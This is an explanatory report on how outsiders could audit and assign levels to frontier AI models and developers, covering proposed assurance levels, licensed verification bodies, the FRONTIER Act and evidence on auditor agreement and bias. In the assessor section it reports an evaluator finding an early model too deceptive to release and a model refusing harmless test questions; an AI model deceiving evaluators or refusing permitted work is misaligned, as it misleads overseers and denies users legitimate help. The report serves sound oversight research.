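Audits differ in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. An AAL applies to the audit, not the model or the developer, so an audit at the highest level could still conclude that a model is dangerous.

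| Level | What the auditors rely on | What they can establish | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Frontier AI in general, as a starting point |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less on the company's statements | Risks across the company | The most advanced developers, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions than at AAL-2 | The same, with more confidence | Nobody yet, because it isn't feasible |
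| AAL-4 | Direct verification wherever a false claim could matter | That the company hasn't deceived them in any important way | Nobody yet, because it isn't feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that its model can't usefully help someone make a biological weapon. At AAL-1, the auditors might run their own tests on the model but mostly trust the company's account of its training. At AAL-2, they might also interview the staff who tested it, read the records of the decision to release it, and ask about versions that only employees use. At AAL-4, they would have to rule out that the company had given them a less dangerous model than the one it sells.

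Audits at higher levels take longer and cost more because the auditors check more for themselves. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, so many of today's outside assessments probably fall short of it. They recommend AAL-1 for any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best systems.

Under these recommendations, even an audit of the most advanced developers couldn't rule out a determined lie. CMMI appraisals have a similar weakness, since organizations have given lead appraisers documents that belonged to someone else. An audit can still catch honest mistakes and careless claims, and lying to an auditor is riskier than exaggerating in a press release.

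A bigger worry is that customers who see "AAL-2" next to a model's name may take it for a safety grade, because most AI ladders rate the system rather than the audit. Carmakers' suppliers already stretch J3016's driving automation levels with labels such as "L2+". An audit report should therefore give its conclusion as prominently as its assurance level.

### Who would check the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies in the early 2000s. The government would give final approval to the new body's standards. As a nonprofit, the body could pay more than a government agency and so attract better AI experts.

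In CMMI, by contrast, no outside authority has to approve ISACA's rules. Like CMMI, which has different certifications for levels 4 and 5, the proposal calls for different certifications for different kinds of work. It would also limit developers' freedom to seek out a lenient auditor and make people wait before moving between jobs at auditors and developers, in either direction.

Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, cofounded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote this kind of auditing. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says that AVERI is a think tank and doesn't plan to become a regular auditor, although it wants to run some pilot audits. Its staff helped write AEF-1, the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations. Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard". A "gold standard" would settle practical questions, such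 as when auditors should see information about training and whether they should use laptops issued by the developer.

AVERI has also built BenchRisk, a tool for judging the quality of benchmarks. Auditors could use it inside a company to report how good the company's private tests are without revealing the questions. The institute has no authority over anyone, so for now it can only put what Brundage calls "soft pressure" on auditors. Its donors include foundations, an AI insurance company and some current and former employees of frontier AI developers, but no single donor provides most of its money.

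Brundage thinks requiring government approval before a company releases a model will rarely, if ever, be the right approach. Amodei, by contrast, wants a government agency to be able to hold a model back. An audit could inform either system, but Brundage's would rely more on customers, insurers and investors to act on the result.

### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, who later cofounded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had already proposed licensing private bodies to oversee AI. A government would decide what outcomes it wanted, such as an acceptable rate of accidents, and license private regulators. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching the outcomes, and the government would monitor the results and could revoke a license.

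Fathom, a nonprofit that accepts no corporate donations, has developed a version of this and calls the auditors independent verification organizations (IVOs). A government sets the safety outcomes and licenses the IVOs, which use their own methods to test whether an AI system meets those outcomes. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares the job to an independent crash test and contrasts it with checking a company's paperwork.

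A company might volunteer for verification because customers trust verified products, because insurers will cover them, or because the law gives some protection from lawsuits. Fathom would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as those from biological weapons or loss of control, and leave it voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. It concedes that a competitive market fits the voluntary part better. This seems right, because a company that has to buy verification may look for the most lenient verifier, while one that volunteers at least wants customers to believe the result.

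CMMI lead appraisers also compete for clients, but they all apply the same method, whereas IVOs would compete partly on method. This competition could produce better tests, but two developers might then pass quite different ones.

Virginia ordered a study of licensing private auditors in April 2026, and Connecticut authorized a voluntary pilot in May. The market is still small. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* (2026) reports that panelists at the group's February workshop in Paris said industry demand was too weak and venture capitalists were reluctant to invest.

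### The bill in Congress

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would have made the director of the US center, then still called CAISI, responsible for licensing IVOs. Large frontier developers would have had to hire an IVO. The sponsors chose private bodies because they considered them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator", according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026).

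The federal draft went further than a bill the Illinois legislature had just passed, which also required third-party audits. IAPP's *A View from DC* points out that the draft added specialized, licensed auditors, two audits a year and liability protection for the auditors.

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced these provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). In September it was still pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. If it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

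The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the licensing power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead of the center. It also requires fewer companies to hire an IVO. Only "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need one. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own safety framework, but that auditor wouldn't need a license. Nat Purser, AVERI's director of US policy, had concerns about the June draft but called the new version the "strongest" AI safety proposal so far, in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

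To get a license, an applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate.

For the assessment, the developer would have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to its staff and systems, including models it uses only internally. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer would have less chance to soften it. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another 7 days to say whether the plan was enough. The developer would then publish a redacted version of the report.

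An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary would then have some of the power that a milestone decision authority has over a defense program, but only in an emergency.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license of an IVO that seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or relied on obsolete methods. An IVO could also lose its license if a model it had verified proved to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make. CMMI has nothing this strict, since a lead appraiser doesn't lose certification just because a client's software later fails.

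The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The exception is willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. That protection might persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but it would leave the fear of losing a license as their main reason to be careful.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the developer would still choose its capability thresholds and decide whether a model had reached them. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate. So although the licensing resembles CMMI's, the IVO's job is closer to that of a defense reviewer, who examines a level someone else has proposed.

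OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, from around the same time as the June draft, would require less than that draft. Developers would hire their own auditors, who would not need a government license, and the center would set the audit method but not the safety outcomes. Fathom considers this the weakest of the main proposals on independence. Anthropic's framework from the same month called for licensing and would let the government block a model that outside assessors found too dangerous.

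### Certificates for AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes having an outside body certify levels more directly. Its scale is based on the user's role, which is operator at level 1, then collaborator, consultant, approver and, at level 5, observer. For example, an agent that books travel and stops for approval before it pays would be at level 4, or at level 5 if it paid without asking.

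An "autonomy certificate" would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical makeup and the setting it works in. A third party would issue it after examining evidence from the developer. An agent might be certified at level 5 for sorting a company's old files but only at level 3 for handling customers' money.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, much as SAE International's J3016 standard treats a driving level as design intent. A highly capable agent can be at level 1 if its developer built it to wait for instructions. Unlike under J3016, an outsider confirms the level. This is more practical for agents than for driving systems because the assessor can often check whether the software stops and asks.

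Other companies, such as banks, could also refuse access to any agent without a certificate, which would give developers a reason to apply even if no law required it. But the scheme would do little about dangerous capabilities, because a level 1 agent could still help its operator plan a cyberattack.

### Who could assess and who could license

METR and Apollo Research, two organizations that evaluate AI models, have the most relevant experience as assessors. In 2025, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release and relied partly on the company's written answers about matters it couldn't check itself. The same year, Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it was too deceptive. Anthropic published that advice when it released a later version. Both produced useful findings, but they needed the developer's permission to do the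 work, and Apollo had no power to stop a release.

Large accounting firms are used to handling confidential records and managing conflicts of interest, and under the EU's Digital Services Act some have audited how big online platforms manage risks to their users. They have much less experience testing whether a model can write working cyberattacks. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO hire specialists for part of an assessment while staying responsible for all of it, so an accounting firm could work with a group like Apollo.

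Other private firms already certify AI developers against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organization manages its use and development of AI. Schellman, an American firm, certified Anthropic in January 2025. Because an accreditation body had authorized Schellman to do so, this is the closest existing match to licensed private assessment of a frontier developer. However, the certificate covers the company's management system and does not assign a capability level, so a company could meet the standard and still train a model that crosses a dangerous threshold.

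Accreditation bodies could also license auditors. The ANSI National Accreditation Board accredited Schellman, and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service does similar work. They know how to watch auditors at work and suspend the bad ones, but they need a standard to accredit against, and ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't cover capability thresholds.

The US center knows more about testing models and could advise on licenses, even though the FRONTIER Act would give the decision to the Under Secretary. The center's small budget and rapid changes of director would make it a weak licensor on its own. ISACA already runs CMMI and now has an AI maturity product, experience that neither the center nor the proposed Under Secretary's office can match. But that product rates how an organization works, and ISACA has no legal power to make a developer take part or hand over a model.

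### Auditing without an agreed standard

Critics object that auditors have no agreed standard to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this objection to OpenAI's blueprint, saying that its third-party audits and other requirements rely on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". It describes the blueprint as a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites. If a law requires audits before anyone knows how to do them, they may become a formality.

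Brundage and colleagues agree that auditing needs meaningful standards, but they think it can begin before the set is complete. An auditor can already verify a company's specific claims and compare its practices with its own policies, current regulations and industry best practice. They recommend starting at AAL-1 for this reason, and funding research and pilot audits to make the higher levels possible.

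That works well for factual claims. If a developer says that only 50 employees can copy its most capable model, an auditor can look at the access records. It works less well for a company's own safety policy, because a company with a loose policy can follow it perfectly. The FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit has this weakness, and for developers below the "very large" threshold it is the only audit the bill requires.

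Supporters of the bill treat the objection as an argument in its favor. King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that the government can't simply pay the center to run the tests because "the tests don't exist yet." On this view, competing IVOs would invent them. Fathom emphasizes that the law would still set one public standard for all IVOs.

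That public standard leaves much to the auditor's judgment. Under the bill, risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Two IVOs could agree on the chance that a model would contribute to such an incident but reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about the value of its medical uses. CMMI appraisers also use judgment, but they all compare a practice with the same written description.

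The bill requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments within 180 days after it becomes law. These requirements could narrow the differences. By comparison, the Department of Defense had a maturity model available from 1991 but made evaluations compulsory for its largest software programs only in 1999.

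## Can an outsider establish the level?

Whether an outsider can establish a level depends on what the level describes. Levels on the three engineering ladders describe an intended role, a demonstrated ability or an organization's usual practice, and each needs different evidence.

J3016, TRLs and CMMI each have a rough counterpart in AI. An agent's autonomy level resembles a J3016 role because it depends on which decisions the designer left to the user. A model's capability level resembles a TRL, and a rating of a developer's safety practices would resemble a CMMI rating.

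| What the level describes | Engineering example | Main evidence | AI counterpart | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended role | J3016 level | Design documents and the maker's instructions | An agent's autonomy level | Customers can change an agent's role after buying it |
| Demonstrated ability | TRL | Test results | A model's capability level | A general model has no single intended use, and a failed test doesn't prove that it lacks an ability |
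| Usual practice | CMMI maturity level | Records and interviews | A rating of a developer's safety practices | A developer makes few major release decisions |

### Intended roles

Six large carmakers, including Ford, Toyota and Volkswagen, tried to write down a method for classifying driving features. Tellis, Engelman and colleagues (2016) reported the results to NHTSA, which sponsored the work, in *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety*. The method consists of five yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, and the answers lead to one of the J3016 levels.

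The consortium applied the questions to Toyota's Automated Highway Driving Assistant, starting from a published description. The description showed that the system controlled both steering and speed, which answered the first two questions. It was incomplete on the next question, whether a driver had to supervise, so the consortium relied on Toyota's own view that human supervision was necessary and classified the system as Level 2.

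An outsider can sometimes determine a feature's level from the company's publicity. General Motors had announced that its Super Cruise system still required the driver's attention, which was enough to classify it as Level 2, but this information also came from the manufacturer. Tellis and colleagues concluded that nobody could classify a feature correctly without the manufacturer's description of its proper use. In their plan for safety tests, the manufacturer would likewise first state the level on a form, and testers would then check whether the feature met the safety principles for that level.

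The conclusion suited the carmakers, since it left them in charge of the most important facts. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could answer the supervision question by watching the car, and SAE International gives much the same reason in section 8.2 of J3016 for having manufacturers assign levels. The consortium didn't ask several people to classify the same features independently, so its work doesn't show how often they would agree once they had the maker's description.

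An assessor can often check whether an AI agent stops to ask for approval, but a business that buys the agent may be able to change when it stops. Suppose the maker designed an agent to stop before every payment, and a customer switches that step off. The agent now makes payments without approval, although its model and its maker's intentions haven't changed. An assessor would have to rate each customer's version separately or rate the highest autonomy the software allows. The second option is more practical, and an outsider with a copy of the software could probably do it.

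### Organizational practices

Some of the best evidence on whether assessors agree comes from the SPICE trials of the 1990s, which tested a draft international standard for assessing how organizations develop software. SPICE was separate from CMMI, but its assessors also judged practices from documents and interviews. They rated each practice as fully, largely, partially or not adequate, a scale much like the one CMMI teams use now.

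A simple percentage of agreement can be misleading. Suppose two assessors each pass 80 of the same 100 practices, and they give the same verdict on 80 of the 100. That sounds good, but if each had handed out 80 passes at random, they would still have agreed on about 68, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa (κ), which takes out the agreement expected by chance:

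κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

El Emam, Briand and Smith (1996), in *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, studied an assessment at a British aircraft company with 5,000 employees. For each of 15 processes, such as testing software or planning a project, one assessor from inside the company and one from outside attended the same interviews. Each took notes and rated the practices before the two discussed them. The insiders had five days of training and didn't assess projects they had worked on.

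The two assessors agreed perfectly on four of the 15 processes. Nine, including those four, met the researchers' minimum standard of a kappa above 0.4. One of the other six failed even though the assessors agreed on 94% of its ratings. Nearly all those ratings were the same, so chance alone would have produced a lot of agreement, which kappa corrects for.

In three of the other failures, one assessor consistently gave higher ratings than the other, but the higher rater wasn't always the insider. A senior manager at the company rated its software maintenance much lower than the outsider did. On quality assurance, the insider gave the higher ratings and defended them by saying he had inside information, some of which hadn't come up in the interviews. El Emam and colleagues took this as a sign of bias toward the company. The insider may also have been right about the facts, but the study provided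 no way to check.

*Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies* (El Emam, 1998) combined the results of this study with those of three others. Across 70 sets of ratings from seven European organizations, the median kappa was 0.62, and the middle half of the values ran from 0.44 to 0.78. *Evaluating the interrater agreement of process capability rating* (Fusaro, El Emam and Smith, 1997) also found generally high agreement, except on one practice.

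So trained assessors usually agree fairly well about an organization's practices, though not well enough for a buyer to ignore who did the rating. Under CMMI, the weakest practice area limits the maturity level, so even a small disagreement can change the level. If two assessors had a 95% chance of agreeing on each of 20 practice areas, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all 20 only about 36% of the time. But CMMI teams have to reach a consensus, which should remove some individual quirks. El Emam also expected teams to be more consistent than the single assessors in these trials.

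A larger limitation is that the assessors in each trial saw the same evidence. El Emam explained that separate interviews would have cost more, and that employees might have learned from the first interview what to say in the second. The trials therefore measured whether people judge the same evidence alike, not whether two teams would find the same evidence. The second question is closer to what an AI developer and an outside auditor disagree about.

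A rating of a developer's safety practices would also rest on less evidence. A CMMI team can sample from many projects, and a software company makes estimates constantly. Anthropic writes a Risk Report every three to six months, so an assessor might have only two to four from the past year. The assessor could read them all, but they would be weak evidence of how the company will behave when a commercially important model is close to a threshold. An assessor could learn more from smaller, more frequent decisions, such as how staff handle a failed safety test or a request to skip one.

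### Demonstrated ability

An outsider with the test records should find a TRL easier to check than a maker's intentions, but there is less evidence that assessors agree on the number. Townes (2026), in *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity*, found no sign that anyone had established the reliability of NASA's scale. He clarified its definitions, added a level 0, and asked people experienced in judging technologies to rate ten of them from one- or two-page summaries. Five took part, and four rated all ten.

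The raters disagreed widely, giving the first technology levels of 2, 3, 5, 5 and 9. On a statistical measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the four who rated everything scored about zero. When they rated the same technologies again at least two weeks later, they scored 0.21, still too low to rule out chance in such a small group. They agreed more with their own earlier ratings, scoring about 0.56.

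This was a small pilot study whose raters had little training and worked from marketing-style summaries instead of test records. A defense team that can question the contractor should do much better. Raters have also done better with clearer instructions. Ten people using a TRL checklist adapted for health and social research agreed closely on six cases, with an agreement score of 0.90. Still, the pilot gives reason for caution about rating a technology from a company's summary, and the public often has little else for a new AI model.

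Capability levels differ from TRLs in two ways that make an outsider's job harder. First, a general AI model has no single intended use. Engineers can define a relevant environment for a missile's sensor because they know what the missile is for. People use the same AI model to write essays, find software flaws and answer medical questions, and it may be reliable at one of these and poor at another.

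An overall level depends on which tasks the assessor chooses. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found that people and AI models struggle with different tasks. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects in pictures, which people found easy, was among the models' weakest tasks. Morris and colleagues' level 2 requires a model to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, so an assessor who included many logic tasks could place a model higher than an assessor who included many counting tasks.

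The other difference is what follows from a failed test. If an Army sensor hasn't worked in the rain, the cautious decision is to deny it the higher TRL. The cautious decision is less obvious when a tester can't get an AI model to break into a well-defended computer system, because the model may be unable to do it or the tester may not have found the right instructions. An outsider can establish that a model has an ability by seeing it succeed, but a failure is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

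### One model, several scores

Even a simple test can give very different results depending on how often the tester repeats it. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions formed 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

Suppose a model gets one question right on five of its six tries. Its single-try accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Any four of those tries include at least one right answer, so the model scores 100% if it has to succeed at least once in four tries. If it has to succeed on all four, it scores 33%, because only five of the 15 ways to pick four tries leave out the wrong answer.

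Across the whole test, the five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to get all four variants right on four tries each, making 16 correct answers in a row. All five scored 100% when only one of the 16 answers had to be right. Small differences between models also grew when all 16 had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries, but 29.4 points behind on getting all 16 right.

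The amount of effort a model puts into reasoning before it answers, which developers let users choose, also mattered. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 right in 35.3% of the groups at low effort and in 67.6% at its highest setting, while Gemini 4 Neon's score hardly changed. A tester who used low effort to save money would therefore badly underrate Claude Sonnet 5.5 but not Gemini 4 Neon. The scores for succeeding at least once stayed close to 100% at either setting, though extra effort might raise those too on harder questions.

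The right score depends on what the level is for. A hospital that lets an agent update patient records needs it to succeed every time. Someone attacking a computer network can keep trying and may need to succeed only once. An assessor checking a capability threshold for cyberattacks should therefore give a model many tries at high effort and look at its best results, while an assessor deciding whether a model is ready for hospital work should look at how often it fails. The two could put the same model at quite different levels without either making a mistake. Anyone publishing a level should therefore report the number of tries and the effort setting.

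Kelly and colleagues chose questions that AI models had already got wrong, so the scores don't show how reliable the models are in everyday work. They also wanted to measure the models alone, so they provided no tools, such as web search or a way to run code. Their results therefore can't show how much tools would change a level. Testing without tools would make little sense for a cyberattack threshold, since a real attacker would use them. But two testers who supply different tools are rating different systems, so the definition of the level should state which tools the model gets.

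Judging the answers seems less of a problem, at least for short questions with clear answers. Kelly and colleagues had two AI models separately sort the wrong answers by cause, and the models agreed on 84% of them (kappa 0.81). That is higher agreement than for most of the SPICE ratings, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. Both judges were also among the models tested, and their agreement doesn't show that they were right.

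### What testers miss from outside

Kelly and colleagues work for Google, but they tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models by sending questions and grading the answers, much as a customer could. This method was enough to find large differences in reliability, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether a model had a dangerous ability.

One obstacle for an outside tester is that models refuse some requests. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time in this test, although the questions were harmless, and this lowered its score for getting all 16 answers right from 67.4% to 63.0%. A well-protected model should refuse nearly all questions about building weapons, so an outside tester couldn't tell whether it could answer correctly. The developer can test a version without the safeguards, which is the version that matters if a thief might steal the model and remove them.

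Outsiders also depend on the developer to tell them which model they are testing. Before the final tests, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Kelly and colleagues knew this and left the older model out. A tester who didn't know could have published the newer model's score under the older model's name.

A high score can be misleading if the model saw the questions during training. To reduce that risk, Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions. An outsider who relies on a public test would need the developer's training records to check whether the model had seen the questions. The developer can also train a copy of the model specifically for a dangerous task to see how good it could become. An outsider usually can't do this with a model that runs only on the developer's computers.

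Because of these gaps, readers need to know how much access a tester had. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels would indicate this, among other things. But the level can be hard to determine even with full access. OpenAI needed more than three weeks of further testing to settle whether Astra was Critical.

### A blind test of access

The best way to find out how much access matters would be to have two teams rate the same model, with neither knowing the other's rating or the developer's own. Both would use the same written definitions and have the same time and computing budget, because extra effort alone can change a score. One team would get only what a customer gets, while the other would also get a version without safeguards, the training records and interviews with the developer's staff.

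With two teams, it would be hard to tell whether a difference in ratings came from access or from one team being stricter or more skilled. Four teams would be better, with the organizers drawing lots to decide which two got inside access. If two teams with the same access disagreed, the likely cause would be vague definitions or differences in judgment. If the teams with inside access agreed with each other but not with the outsiders, access would be the more likely cause. The teams would need to rate many separate abilities on several models, since one rating of one model is too little to calculate a kappa.

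The SPICE assessors rated separately, then met and settled their differences. The AI teams could do the same and record which evidence changed anyone's mind. If one kind of evidence usually changed minds, such as tests without safeguards, developers could give it to outside assessors without opening all their files. If the outsiders usually reached the same levels as the teams with inside access, developers would have a weak case for saying that only they can assign levels. If the teams with inside access regularly found higher levels of dangerous ability, regulators should treat an outsider's rating as a minimum.

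## Does dependence on the rated party bend the rating?

An assessor with full access to a model can still report the wrong level if the developer pays the assessor, chooses the assessor or decides who gets access next time. Whether the reported level is too high or too low depends on which error would benefit the developer.

### Who gains from a high or a low level

A rated party benefits from a high level when that level helps it sell something or obtain money, and from a low level when a higher one would impose duties on it. Tesla's declarations of Level 2 in California and Level 4 in Texas fit this pattern.

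| Rating | What a high level brings | What a low level brings | Level the rated party probably prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | Funding and a passed milestone | Delay and more tests | High |
| CMMI maturity level | Contracts | Lost bids | High |
| J3016 level | Permission to operate without a driver, in some places | Freedom from rules for autonomous vehicles, in some places | Depends on the law |
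| General AI capability | Customers and investors | Less attention | High |
| Danger threshold | Safeguards and delay | An earlier, cheaper release | Low |

Claims of AGI can also move money between companies. Under the old AGI clause, OpenAI could gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, so an assessor working for either company would have had a reason to favor its client.

Danger thresholds mostly give developers the opposite incentive, to seek a low rating, although a Critical rating for cyberattacks may also be good publicity, since security companies would pay for a model with those skills. A developer launching a new model would probably like outsiders to find it very good at programming but not dangerous at hacking. Those abilities overlap a good deal, so an assessor who rated both could treat a large gap between the ratings as a reason to test again.

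An assessor can help a client without lying, because the definitions often allow two defensible answers and the assessor can choose the one the client prefers. CMMI lead appraisers face this temptation whenever a sponsor wants a particular level, and ISACA has its own conflict of interest because it combines roles. Evidence from credit ratings suggests that the amount of business at stake matters. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business to lose.

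### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues also ran the best experiment on this question. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factories in the experiment hired private auditors, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the state's pollution control board.

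The scheme already had safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

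The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
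- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. For particles in the air, auditors had reported only 7% of plants above the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings exceeded it. Auditors had put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. Many auditors seem to have made up numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

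Under the new system, that figure fell to about 5%. Some false reporting continued, and auditors still put 39% of plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. The researchers compared each firm's readings across the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system. The improvement therefore can't be due only to more honest firms joining the new system. It also can't be due to extra money making firms more careful, since that should have improved their work under both systems.

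Plants under the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary.) A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

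The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters made nearly all the reductions. The board's pattern of enforcement probably explains this, since it ordered or threatened a shutdown in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was up to 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed what plants did only where the plants expected a severe penalty.

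### Which change made the difference

The researchers introduced the changes together and had too few plants to test each one separately, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat readings.

The evidence on bonuses for accuracy, which began a year after the other changes, is weaker. Reported pollution had been falling at plants under the new system, but when the bonuses began at the start of the second year, it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. That would fit auditors becoming more truthful, but something else could have changed at the same time.

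The repeat readings alone may also have improved accuracy. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately after one of their clients had received a surprise visit, though Duflo and colleagues treat this finding as tentative.

Nothing comparable exists for random assignment or central payment. The argument for them is that the other changes would be easy to defeat without them. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, even with a flat fee and some repeat readings. But random assignment alone wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

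The old system limited an audit firm to three years in a row with the same plant, and auditors still misreported more than a quarter of readings. Rotation may do little if the plant also picks the next auditor.

### Cybersecurity scores that contractors gave themselves

US defense contractors have scored their own cybersecurity for years, and the government has rechecked some of the scores. A contractor that meets all 110 security requirements scores 110, and the lowest possible score is −203. Under the method described in the Federal Register (2020), contractors do the "Basic" assessment themselves and the government does the "Medium" and "High" ones. Officials review the contractor's written security plan in a Medium assessment and also check its systems on site in a High one.

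In September 2022, an official from the Defense Department's assessment center presented two sets of scores for 16 contractors. The contractors' self-assessments averaged about 56, but the government's Medium assessments averaged about −58, according to Etactics' *Cyber AB September Town Hall* (2022). The gap of about 114 points is more than a third of the whole scale.

That is a large gap, but the sample was small and Etactics doesn't say how the center chose it. If the center picked contractors whose scores looked doubtful, the average contractor's score would be more accurate than those in the sample. A company that had secured its computers could also lose points in a Medium assessment for describing the work badly. The center also thought some contractors might have misunderstood the requirements, in which case their scores were wrong by mistake rather than inflated to win business.

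A larger group of scores changed after the department announced in March 2022 that it would start these checks. More than 150 contractors' scores fell by over 100 points, and one went from perfect to the worst possible, while some others rose significantly. The announcement may have prompted honest companies to reread the requirements, but it also gave those that had exaggerated a reason to correct their scores before an official did. Either way, the prospect of a check made some self-assessments more accurate.

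The Department of Defense had planned to rely less on contractors' own scores. Between 2018 and 2023, its inspector general (DoD OIG) published five audits on contractors' inconsistent use of the security rules. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program, which is unrelated to CMMI, was meant to verify compliance. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that companies with less sensitive information would still assess themselves. Those with sensitive defense information would need an accredited private assessor, and the government would assess those with the most critical information.

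The phase requiring private assessors was due to begin on November 10, 2026, but the Trump administration suspended it in July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*. The department wanted to consider the burden on small businesses, a reasonable concern given its estimate that a single assessment could cost up to $117,768.

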